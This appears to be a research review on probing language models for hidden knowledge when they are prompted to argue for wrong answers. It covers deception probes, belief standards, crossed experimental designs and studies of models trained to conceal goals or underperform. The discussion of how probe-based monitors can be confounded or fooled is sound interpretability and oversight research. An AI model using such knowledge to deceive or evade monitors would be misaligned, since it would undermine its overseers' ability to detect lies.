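The probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the final position, because combining several positions gave worse results. It was trained on the arguments themselves, so it tests whether they contain information that predicts the label, not whether a truth probe trained on other text would still track truth in them without retraining.

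Probe accuracy rose with model size, from little or no better than chance on the 1.5-billion-parameter models to 70–80% on the Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and more than 90% on the larger DeepSeek model. Accuracy was near chance in early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and then declined slightly. The DeepSeek result may be due to the fact that a reasoning model often works out the right answer before writing its response. If that reasoning was still in the context, the final token's activations could reflect it.

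The models did not always write the assigned argument. In their analysis of instruction following, Boxo and colleagues report that 66.5% of responses from the smallest Qwen model counted as deceptive, compared with 79.2% from the largest. Models followed the instructions less well when the assigned option was wrong. Excluding these failures could bias the sample towards wrong options that are easy to defend, including some that the model does not firmly reject.

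For comparison, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini read the question, the options and the argument, and judged whether the argument was deceptive. GPT-4o was 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate in most cases, though its lead narrowed on arguments from the reasoning models. Boxo and colleagues consider their probes competitive with these text-only judges, particularly on larger models. GPT-4o can answer the question itself and check whether the argument agrees, so its accuracy doesn't show whether arguments for wrong options are also worded differently from arguments for correct ones. A classifier trained only on the words of the arguments, like those Garg and Kirin used as controls, would test that.

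### Twenty to a hundred directions

Boxo and colleagues also counted how many directions predicted the label. They trained a probe, removed its direction w from every activation h, and trained another on what was left:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

They repeated this until accuracy fell to chance, which took about 20 rounds on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and the larger DeepSeek model.

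These counts do not mean that a model has 100 separate features for deception, because many of the directions may depend on a single difference between two averages, as in Roger's experiments with perpendicular probes. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, which let that difference spread over more coordinates. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses the same procedure as one of several probe designs to test whether detecting deception takes more than one direction.

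### What the probe could be reading

The prompt uses the same words for right and wrong options, so the probe cannot succeed by detecting an instruction to lie, as a probe could in experiments that compare honest and dishonest system prompts. The assigned options may still differ in form. For example, one question asks what a strategic alliance is. The wrong option is a formal agreement to share knowledge, and the right one is a formal agreement committing two or more firms to exchange resources to produce products or services. The right option is longer and more specific. If right options are often like this in the dataset, a probe could learn to recognise arguments for short, general options.

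A probe could also rely on the argument's quality. An earlier version of *Caught in the Act* prints a model's argument for the wrong definition of a strategic alliance. The argument lists benefits of sharing knowledge, such as lower costs, faster growth and greater trust, but hardly explains why sharing knowledge defines an alliance. A probe could detect this kind of vagueness without representing whether the definition is right. The example also shows that an assigned answer can be only slightly wrong, since almost every sentence in the argument reasonably describes strategic alliances and the only error is that the definition is incomplete.

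The probe could also be detecting the model's default belief. Suppose a model would pick the right option on 80 of 100 questions if left to choose, and a probe perfectly detects whether the model is defending the option it would have rejected. The probe classifies the arguments for both options correctly on those 80 questions and incorrectly on the other 20, so its accuracy against the answer key is 80%. A probe that detects the truth but makes random errors 20% of the time gets the same score.

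Scoring the probes against the model's own choices would separate these two cases. The belief probe's accuracy would rise to 100%. The truth probe would agree with the model when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time if their errors are independent. The improvement with model size does not distinguish the two cases, because larger models also answer more of the questions correctly.

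Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception. They say that models arguably lack the consistency that intentions require, and that the explicit prompts used in the study strongly influence the results. Their probe shows that activations at the end of an argument carry information about whether the assigned option is wrong, but not whether that information comes from the model's knowledge or from the text the model has written.

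### Measuring beliefs before the debate

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* measured what each model believed before it argued, on the grounds that a debater convinced of a wrong answer could argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the right one.

The researchers started with 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. One was whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered every question five times, and the researchers took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then paraphrased the questions and discarded any on which at least one model changed its position, which left 145.

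All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. In consultancy, this held both when the model had chosen its side and when the researchers had assigned it. The lower win rate on the other side therefore seems to come from arguing against the model's belief rather than from being assigned a side.

The judge's own opinions may explain part of this result. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to reach the same verdict on a question regardless of who was arguing, with average agreement of 77.7% in consultancy and about 85% in the two debate formats. If it shared the debaters' moral views, debaters arguing for their own beliefs would often also be arguing for the judge's. Their advantage would then be weak evidence about how hard it is to argue insincerely.

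GPT-5 compared arguments that a model had written for and against its own belief. It rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest that lying may produce more elaborate arguments because it takes more effort, but they are unsure whether this idea from human psychology applies to models. An unpopular position may also need more evidence. Either way, a probe trained on such arguments could separate the two kinds by how elaborate they are. Any consistent difference could let it do this, even if the false arguments are the better ones.

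The researchers describe their measure of belief as relatively weak. Their questions also have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can distinguish what the model believes from the answer it was assigned, but not from what is true.

### When the model does not disbelieve an assigned falsehood

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes is false, so even a true statement can be one. Suppose again that a model would choose the right option on 80 of 100 questions, and that arguing does not change its beliefs. In the falsehood arm, 20 of its 100 arguments defend an option it believes is right. In the truth arm, 20 defend a right answer that it believes is wrong. Labels taken from the answer key are therefore wrong about the model's beliefs for a fifth of the arguments in each arm.

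A model may also have no settled belief, or the assigned option may be nearly right, as in the question about strategic alliances. The prompt can change the belief too, so Cooney and colleagues use their prompted lies mainly to compare detectors.

Hollinsworth and colleagues say that one way to establish belief is to remove the pressure to answer falsely while changing the context as little as possible. For a consultant, this means deleting the assignment but keeping the question, the options and the prompt format. This measures only default belief.

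### A design that separates the readings

An experiment can separate truth, default belief and assigned answer by varying all three. On a question with two options, the model's default answer and the answer it must defend can each be right or wrong, which gives four groups of arguments. After each argument, a researcher applies a frozen probe to a sentence stating the right answer and to one stating the wrong answer. The margin is the first score minus the second, so a positive margin favours the right answer.

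The table uses invented numbers to show the pattern of margins for readouts that follow only one thing.

| What the readout follows | Default right, assigned right | Default right, assigned wrong | Default wrong, assigned right | Default wrong, assigned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Default belief | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Default confidence | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Assigned answer, or the belief of a sincere persona | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
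| The answer that the prompt did not assign | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Likelihood of the sentence after the argument | 1.5 | −1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| An irrelevant mention of the right answer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| An irrelevant mention of the wrong answer | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

For default confidence, the table assumes the model is 95% sure of its answer when it is right and 70% sure when it is wrong, and doubles the difference between the probabilities of the two answers. The likelihood row assumes that which sentence is more expected depends much more on the argument than on the model's default belief.

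Evidence for hidden knowledge usually comes from consultants that would answer correctly by default but must defend the wrong answer. A positive margin in that column could come from truth, default belief, default confidence, an irrelevant mention of the right answer, or a preference for whichever answer the prompt did not assign. The other three columns help distinguish these explanations.

Earlier tests cover only part of this table. For example, the "expectation-inverted" data in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* pair true and false statements with a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. As with the forced-opposite questions, the true statements always disobey the prompt, so a probe could do well by giving such statements higher scores.

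A real readout may mix several influences. Let d be 1 if the default answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and let g be the same for the assigned answer. If the influences add up, then

margin = t + b·d + a·g,

where t, b and a are the strengths of truth, default belief and the assigned answer. Write M(RW) for the average margin when the default answer is right and the assigned answer is wrong, and name the other averages in the same way. Then

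- t = [M(RR) + M(RW) + M(WR) + M(WW)] / 4
- b = [M(RR) + M(RW) − M(WR) − M(WW)] / 4
- a = [M(RR) − M(RW) + M(WR) − M(WW)] / 4

Suppose, again for illustration, that the four averages are 3.5, −0.5, 1.5 and −2.5, in the order of the table's columns. The formulas give t = 0.5, b = 1 and a = 2, so the readout still responds to default belief, but it responds more strongly to the assigned answer. A researcher who looked only at consultants with a right default answer and a wrong assigned one would see a margin of −0.5, and might instead conclude that the consultants had lost the right answer or come to believe the wrong one.

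The averages may not fit this sum exactly. If the assignment moves the readout more on questions where the default answer is wrong, M(WR) − M(WW) will be larger than M(RR) − M(RW). This could happen simply because the model is less confident in its wrong answers.

**Questions the model gets wrong.** Researchers can randomly assign which side a model argues, but not what it believes by default. The questions it gets wrong may be harder or more often involve popular misconceptions, and either difference could affect the readout. Researchers can check for this by using questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong, so that the same questions appear in both categories. The wrong answers should also be consistent across repeated runs and paraphrases of the question.

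Errors in the answer key matter much more here than in an ordinary accuracy test. Suppose a strong model disagrees with the key on 50 of 1,000 questions, and the key is wrong on 20 of those. Then 40% of the model's apparently false beliefs are true. On those 20 questions, a readout that follows the truth would seem to follow default belief instead, so someone needs to check all 50 disagreements by hand.

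To test whether the readout responds to an answer's prominence in the prompt, a researcher can add a sentence that names one of the answers without supporting it. For the question about planets, the researcher could add that Mercury was also a Roman god to half the prompts, and that Venus was also a Roman goddess to the other half, choosing at random and independently of the assigned answer. If the margin moves towards the named planet, the readout responds at least partly to the mention. The option letters and their order should also vary independently, much as Jayabahu changed the letters in the ally and rival game.

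**Prior confidence.** Grouping questions by the model's confidence shows whether the assigned answer has more effect where the model was unsure. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found that the log-probability models gave to their chosen rating on a five-point scale rose by the end of a debate, whether or not the choice had changed. Measuring confidence after the argument could therefore group firmly held beliefs with newly adopted positions, which is a reason to measure it beforehand.

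The table does not show whether the probe tracks the assigned answer or the belief of a persona who sincerely defends it. Separating the two requires giving the same assignment to two personas, one who sincerely believes the answer is Mercury and one who argues for Mercury without believing it.

### Before, during and after the argument

The timing of the reading can affect the result as much as the choice of probe. A probe can score the two test sentences at three points: before the assignment, immediately after it, and after the argument. Suppose the margins for Venus over Mercury are 1.8, 1.5 and −0.4. The assignment then accounts for a fall of 0.3, and the argument for a further 1.9. A single reading at the end would not show how much each contributed. Repeating the test with the same argument in the user's turn would separate the effect of reading the argument from the effect of presenting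 it as the model's own.

Beliefs measured before an argument may not match those measured afterwards. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models take sides on moral dilemmas and safety questions and try to convince each other. They asked for each model's position before and after. Stated beliefs shifted in 54.7% of cases for GPT-5 and 24.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. In a separate test of one-sided persuasion, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while the models' choices of action kept changing as the conversation went on.

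Each model in these debates also read its opponent's case, so the changes do not show that arguing for a position is enough to make a model adopt it. The questions were moral and practical, and beliefs about settled facts may be more stable. A new statement of belief is weak evidence that the underlying belief has changed, because the debate is still in the context. Reporting the initial and final measurements separately avoids treating either as the model's belief throughout the debate.

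Readings taken during the argument are harder to interpret because the model makes different claims at different points. Many of the claims in a case for Mercury are true. If eight true claims score 1 and two false ones score −1, the average is 0.6, even though the conclusion is false. Apollo Research reports a similar problem in a summary of its deception probes in *All Science Papers*. The average score was sometimes wrong even though the individual token scores were reasonable.

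Reading the probe only at the claim that matters is more precise. Tran notes earlier evidence that signals of truthfulness are concentrated in the tokens of the exact answer. But the consultant will usually be defending that claim, so the activation also reflects its effort to argue for it. Reading at the final token of the argument avoids having to choose a claim, though the activation there may reflect the style and completeness of the whole text as well as the answer. To compare answers, it is cleaner to add a complete test sentence after the argument and read the probe at the end of that sentence.

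Another option is to ask the model a question about its argument afterwards and probe its answer. Cooney and colleagues compared a probe averaged over the model's reply with one read at its answer to "Did you lie?". They measured balanced accuracy, which gives lies and honest replies equal weight. On prompted lies, the median was 0.85 for the averaged probe and 0.81 for the follow-up probe. On models trained to conceal something, the averaged probe fell to 0.52 and the follow-up probe to 0.65.

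Asking a model afterward whether its reply was honest is different from asking it which answer is true. A consultant might describe its argument as honest because it did the assigned task, while rejecting the conclusion. It might also stay in its role and defend its honesty, as half of Cooney and colleagues' lie-inducing prompts instructed models to do. Apollo Research found that its probe sometimes gave high deception scores to honest confessions of earlier deception, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the latest statement is a lie.

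### Scoring both answers

Suppose that after the consultant's argument, a probe gives the sentence that Mercury is hotter a score of −0.5 and the sentence that Venus is hotter a score of −1.5. The probe rates the Mercury sentence as closer to true than the Venus sentence. Taken alone, the Mercury score would suggest that the model represents the claim it has just defended as false, because zero was the boundary between true and false in the probe's training data. But the conversation may have lowered both scores.

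Sturgeon and colleagues observed such a shift when they moved from plain text to chat format. The change affected the baseline of their truth probe but not its direction, so they report differences between scores instead of absolute scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues remove a similar bias by asking a follow-up question, supplying "Yes" and "No" in turn as the model's reply, and subtracting one probe score from the other. A consultant's two test sentences can be compared in the same way, as long as each follows an identical copy of the argument.

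The individual scores are also useful. Scores of 3 and 2 have the same difference as 0.5 and −0.5, but in the first pair the probe classifies two incompatible answers as true. Reporting only the margin would hide that the probe no longer separates true from false statements at its original boundary.

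## What must be shown before saying that the model knew

Suppose a consultant argues that Mercury is hotter than Venus, but a frozen probe scores the Venus sentence higher whichever answer the prompt assigned. This result supports a narrower claim than "the consultant knew the answer", which readers will take to mean that the model had the answer available and argued against it anyway.

### Decodable, represented and used

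Researchers can mean several things when they say that a model has the right answer:

- The answer is *decodable* if a classifier can predict it from the activations.
- The model *represents* the answer as true if some internal state of its own marks the answer as true.
- The model *uses* that representation if it affects what the model writes.

A probe alone shows only that the answer can be decoded from the model's activations, because its training doesn't test whether later layers respond to the direction it finds. The probe may even compute part of the answer itself. Suppose the activations for a sentence about two planets encode their distances from the Sun and the thickness of their atmospheres, but not their temperatures. A probe trained on labelled temperature comparisons could learn how much weight to give each property and classify Venus as hotter than Mercury, even though the model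 never computed which was hotter.

A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss this condition, which Harding had proposed for grammatical properties, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). If a probe picks Venus as the hotter planet even when the model consistently takes Mercury to be hotter, the probe has therefore not found what the model believes.

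A failed probe is just as hard to interpret. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cognitive Dissonance* that a model may still use a feature that a probe failed to find.

### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Each is a matter of degree. Mendozza and Søgaard (*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, 2026) tested models against all four, using linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads.

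| Standard | What it requires | What Mendozza and Søgaard found |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | It respects logic, survives rephrasing and covers combined sentences such as "A and B" | Moderate |
| Uniformity | One way of reading it works across subjects | Present when the probe's training data are diverse |
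| Use | The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output | Steering along the probe directions reliably changed behaviour |

No single standard is enough. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled claims, where "true" coincides with properties such as "true and easy to check online". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes with more than 80% accuracy on common facts dropped to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences.

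Researchers can test coherence without labels. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. Contrast-consistent search relied on this standard, but many properties besides truth also satisfy it. Uniformity, which requires a model to track truth in the same way across subjects, would let researchers read the model's beliefs on topics where they don't know the answers. This requirement is partly practical, because a model could track truth differently for each subject, but that would be hard to measure.

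Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs under some philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by its role in thought and behaviour. Their results are weakest on coherence, which claims about knowledge depend on heavily. For example, a researcher who sees a high score for the Venus sentence wants to infer that the model rejects the Mercury sentence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating a probe's probabilities as estimates of how strongly the activations support a claim, not as direct observations of the model's degree of belief, so a readout of 0.9 does not mean that the model is 90% sure.

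The standards also leave a gap for models assigned a side to argue. Uniformity covers changes of subject but not of role, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be within a conversation. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a representation could have met all four standards before the two-sided script began and still reversed each time Gemma changed sides. A researcher who relies on a representation in a consultant should therefore test it again after the consultant is assigned its answer, at least for accuracy on unrelated facts and coherence between rephrased versions of the disputed claim.

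### What steering shows about use

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with an imagined model that must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple to keep someone dry. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends the newspaper, the representation seems to guide its choices. This is a better test than checking whether the push changes the model's verdict on the same sentence, because the model has to reason from the belief to a choice.

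If adding a vector along a truth direction to a model's activations changes its output as intended, the output depends on something along that direction. This does not show what the direction represents, since Marks and Tegmark could also change a model's true/false judgments with a direction that separates likely from unlikely text. It also does not show that the model relies on the direction without the intervention, because a large addition can produce activations that never occur with ordinary text. Adding the same vector after a conversation can even have the opposite effect.

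Steering also doesn't show whose belief the direction represents. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* (2026) reports that models store the content of a belief and the corresponding fact in the same kind of internal slot, and that a separate mechanism selects which one to read. Swapping a part of the activations identified from beliefs into the readout for reality moved that readout 87% to 95% of the way, depending on the model. Steering that changes a consultant's answer could therefore be acting on the beliefs of the role the model is playing.

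An arguer may use its knowledge to decide what to leave out. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, although the two write very different things. A consultant that knows Venus is hotter might therefore never mention atmospheres. To test this, a researcher could push the representation of "Venus is hotter" towards false while the consultant writes, and count how often its arguments mention Venus's atmosphere. If nothing changes, the arguments probably did not depend on that representation, although the model could have relied on another copy of the same information.

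### When the model's own output already ranks the answers

A probe adds little if the model's output contains the same information. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared probes with models' answers on logic problems. Each prompt listed premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe, tested on logical structures absent from its training data, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

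The model seems to know much more than it tells. But its logit margin, the score for YES minus the score for NO, reached an AUROC of 0.887 with no probe at all. If the model may give only these two answers, it says YES whenever

m = u · h > 0,

where h is the final activation and u is the difference between the output weights for YES and NO. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 6 and 5, and two invalid ones have margins of 4 and 3. The ranking is perfect, yet every answer is YES. Moving the threshold from 0 to 4.5 corrects both errors.

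In the real model, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. When Villuri and colleagues fitted one new threshold, always using different logical structures from the ones they tested it on, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it moved the average margin close to zero.

They distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are no better than chance:

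| Situation | Logit margin | Probe | What would recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Informative | Informative | A new threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Informative | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing that a linear probe can find |

The 0.6B model is mostly miscalibrated. The probe's lead over the margin was 0.076 in this model, but only 0.010 and 0.008 in the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In a second task, the small model had to work out where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. On longer paths, the probe scored 0.581 and the margin 0.538, which fits the absent category. On short paths, the scores were 0.704 and 0.587, so the probe found some information that the margin lacked.

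Even the 0.964 overstates how well the small model checks the logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still scored 0.817, so many of the invalid conclusions must have looked implausible on their own.

The "concealed" category can mislead when applied to a consultant. An obedient consultant's margin follows the assigned answer, so its AUROC is about 0.5 when equal numbers of assignments are right and wrong. If a probe still finds the right answer, the result matches the concealed pattern, even though the model would give that answer if asked without the assignment. Researchers should therefore also measure the margin under a neutral prompt, and they should be careful with lettered options. When arbitrary letters replaced YES and NO, the AUROC of the 4-billion-parameter model's margin fell to 0.03 in one arrangement, an almost complete reversal.

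Probes add less when models write their own conclusions, because the text already reveals a lot about whether the answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues built a baseline from 10 features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness. With labels based on keywords, it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.856 for a probe. With stricter labels from two language-model judges, the baseline scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818 for the 4-billion-parameter model. These models tended to fail by writing fragments, which a reader can see without a probe. A probe trained on consultants' arguments needs to be compared with a similar baseline.

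### Claims of hidden knowledge

*Inside-Out* makes a more careful case that models contain knowledge their output lacks. For each question, it pairs every right answer with every wrong one and measures knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internals ranks these pairs better than any score based on its output probabilities. On about 1,700 questions about facts such as authors and manufacturers, a linear probe beat the best of three output scores in all three models tested. The probe's relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

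One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma answered "BMW" with a probability of 76%. When asked to judge the candidates, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" each a 98% probability of being correct. The probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones, which counts as perfect knowledge under the definition, yet it gave even its top answer only a 46.5% probability of being correct. A perfect ranking therefore doesn't show that the model has a settled belief.

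On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A badly placed threshold can't explain these results, because it doesn't affect the ranking. The size of the gap is less certain, because a better output score might reduce it and because the probe, unlike the output scores, learned from labelled examples.

The same imbalance affects the older comparison by Liu and colleagues, who tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early language models. Probes were more accurate than the models' outputs on all three datasets. But when Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, its output became more accurate than the original model's probe on two of the three.

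They also sorted the disagreements between probes and outputs. In *confabulation*, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is uncertain. In *heterogeneity*, each is more accurate on different questions, so combining them can improve accuracy. For GPT-J on science questions, the combination was 90.5% accurate, compared with 88.6% for the probe and 84.1% for the output. They call a disagreement "deception" only when the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong, and they keep the quotation marks because they make no claim about intentions. Only one dataset had many such cases, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset. A disagreement between a consultant's argument and a probe likewise suggests knowledge only if the probe is confident.

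The most deeply hidden knowledge may be the least relevant to oversight. If a model never produces the right answer in 1,000 attempts, a consultant based on it probably can't use that answer to plan a misleading argument, even if a probe can detect it in the activations.

### Establishing belief without a probe

A model's behaviour may show what it knows without a probe. If a model says Venus whenever anyone asks which planet is hotter, it seems to know the answer, and a consultant based on it that argues for Mercury is arguing against its own knowledge. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) supports this approach. It treats a belief as a hidden quantity that any single output reflects only noisily. It concludes that beliefs in this sense help predict what highly capable models do, based on tests on kidney-disease screening, the game Werewolf and forecasts of social-science experiments.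 In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs, partly because models did little except produce text, but models that act as agents now give researchers much more behaviour to observe.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can provide strong evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept an exam question only if the model gave the same answer in 10 of 10 neutral attempts, and then used a hint to push it towards a different answer. A model that guessed at random between two options would pass this test on about one question in 500. One that chose the same option 80% of the time would pass on about 11% of questions, so some weakly held answers would pass.

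However, repeating a question doesn't reveal a fixed habit. The 0.6B model in the logic experiment would pass a repetition test because it outputs YES for every question, even when the options are reordered. Researchers therefore need to ask each question in opposite forms, such as whether Venus is hotter than Mercury and whether Mercury is hotter than Venus.

Consistent answers also show only what the model believes in the setting where it gives them. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to deny doing so. With free users, it behaved like the original model. Their probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and only 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the persona for free users may believe it has no hidden goal. A researcher who questioned the model only as a free user would have learned little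 about what it believes when talking to business customers. Neutral questions have the same weakness as evidence of what a model believes when it is prompted to act as a consultant.

The approach can also miss knowledge, because a model may answer wrongly when its threshold is badly placed or when it fails to produce an answer that it can recognise as correct. The approach also assumes that the model has no reason to mislead under the neutral prompt. That is reasonable for most current experiments, but not for the future systems that the consultants stand in for.

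Cooney and colleagues divide the evidence for a belief into behaviour, internal activity and how the model acquired the belief, and consider no single method sufficient. Their most useful behavioural test is whether a model acts on a belief in tasks that don't ask about it. They trained models to believe that the user was female, or that the user was male, and to deny knowing the user's gender. One model trained to believe the user was female used feminine forms when it translated a sentence about a trip to a bakery into French. On new tasks of this kind, models based on Qwen 3.5 27B acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 27B did so in 78%.

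A researcher could run a similar test while a consultant is still in its role. Between rounds, the researcher might ask the consultant which planet's lander needs more cooling. If it answers Venus while arguing for Mercury, the right answer is available to it and affects what it does. The private scratchpad in the design of Khan and colleagues could provide more direct evidence, for example if the consultant writes that it should avoid mentioning Venus's atmosphere. Such tests must not supply the answer. Cooney and colleagues warn that starting a model's reply with part of the answer may change the belief the researcher wants to measure.

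Knowing how a model acquired a belief helps to show that it holds the belief, but is not conclusive. A model may not fully adopt an implausible claim from its prompt, and a trained belief may not be active in every context. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a model trained to do badly at mathematics and to deny doing so. Their probe separated its false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63, which rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the behaviour. They take this as evidence that, without the example, the model did not necessarily believe it had the hidden goal. The example may also have given the probe more to detect.

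All these methods share a circularity that Cooney and colleagues describe. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. The verified cases are therefore lies that some method can detect. Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief, which partly explains why a judge that read the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This circularity is less of a problem for a monitor that only flags suspicious arguments, because such a monitor can be useful even if it detects only something correlated with lying.

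### How to word claims about consultants and judges

Researchers usually compare the readouts for the two answers after a consultant has defended the one marked wrong. The table shows how each confound can make this comparison misleading.

| Confound | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| The probe combines facts that the model never combined | Reporting knowledge that the model lacks |
| The probe favours whichever answer the prompt did not assign | Reporting knowledge that the model lacks |
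| The model only leans towards the right answer | Reporting a guess as knowledge |
| The probe follows the assigned answer | Missing knowledge that the model has |
| The argument makes the assigned answer more likely as text | Missing knowledge that the model has |
| The readout follows the belief of a sincere persona | Missing what the ordinary assistant knows |
| One answer is more prominent or sounds more plausible | Either of the above, depending on which answer it is |
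| The answer key is wrong | Calling a correct consultant mistaken, or saying that it "knew" a falsehood |

"The consultant knew and argued against it" describes the model while it was arguing. Consistent neutral answers support the weaker claim that the consultant defended an answer the same model rejects under a neutral prompt. If a frozen probe also passes the crossed design, the researcher can add that the activations still favoured the right answer after the argument. It becomes reasonable to say "knew" when the consultant also acts on the right answer while in its role, as in the scratchpad or the question about landers.

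A readout that favours the assigned answer is not enough to show that the model was "honestly mistaken". If the probe follows the assignment, every consultant defending a wrong answer will look sincere. "Honestly" also implies that the model believed its argument, but a model with no settled view may just be following an instruction. If its neutral answers were wrong too, the researcher can say that the model gave the same wrong answer by default. If they were right and only the readout changed, the researcher can say only that the readout favoured the assigned answer during the argument, which leaves open whether the model's belief changed.

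Both statements also depend on the answer key being correct. Cooney and colleagues had a language model review an existing dataset of answers that models gave under pressure. The reviewing model's judgments differed from the answer key on 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Errors in the key may therefore be more common among the responses labelled as lies.

"The judge was misled by a knowing model" also claims that the model caused the judge's mistake, but judges make mistakes on their own too. Suppose that consultants defend wrong answers to 100 questions, each with a different judge. 30 judges are wrong before the arguments and 50 are wrong afterwards, and none moves from wrong to right. The arguments misled only 20 of the 50 judges who ended up wrong.

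Suppose also that the model's neutral answers were right on 80 of the 100 questions. The 20 misled judges might all have been judging questions on which the neutral answer was right, or the 20 on which it was wrong. The totals fit both possibilities, so the researcher has to match each judge's change of mind to the model's neutral answer on the same question.

Even then, the model's knowledge may have made no difference. If judges change their minds just as often when the model shares the error, the arguments were persuasive whether or not the model knew better. Unless the argument itself contains evidence that the model used what it knew, a researcher can say only that judges switched to wrong answers after reading arguments for them, and that the model rejects those answers under a neutral prompt.
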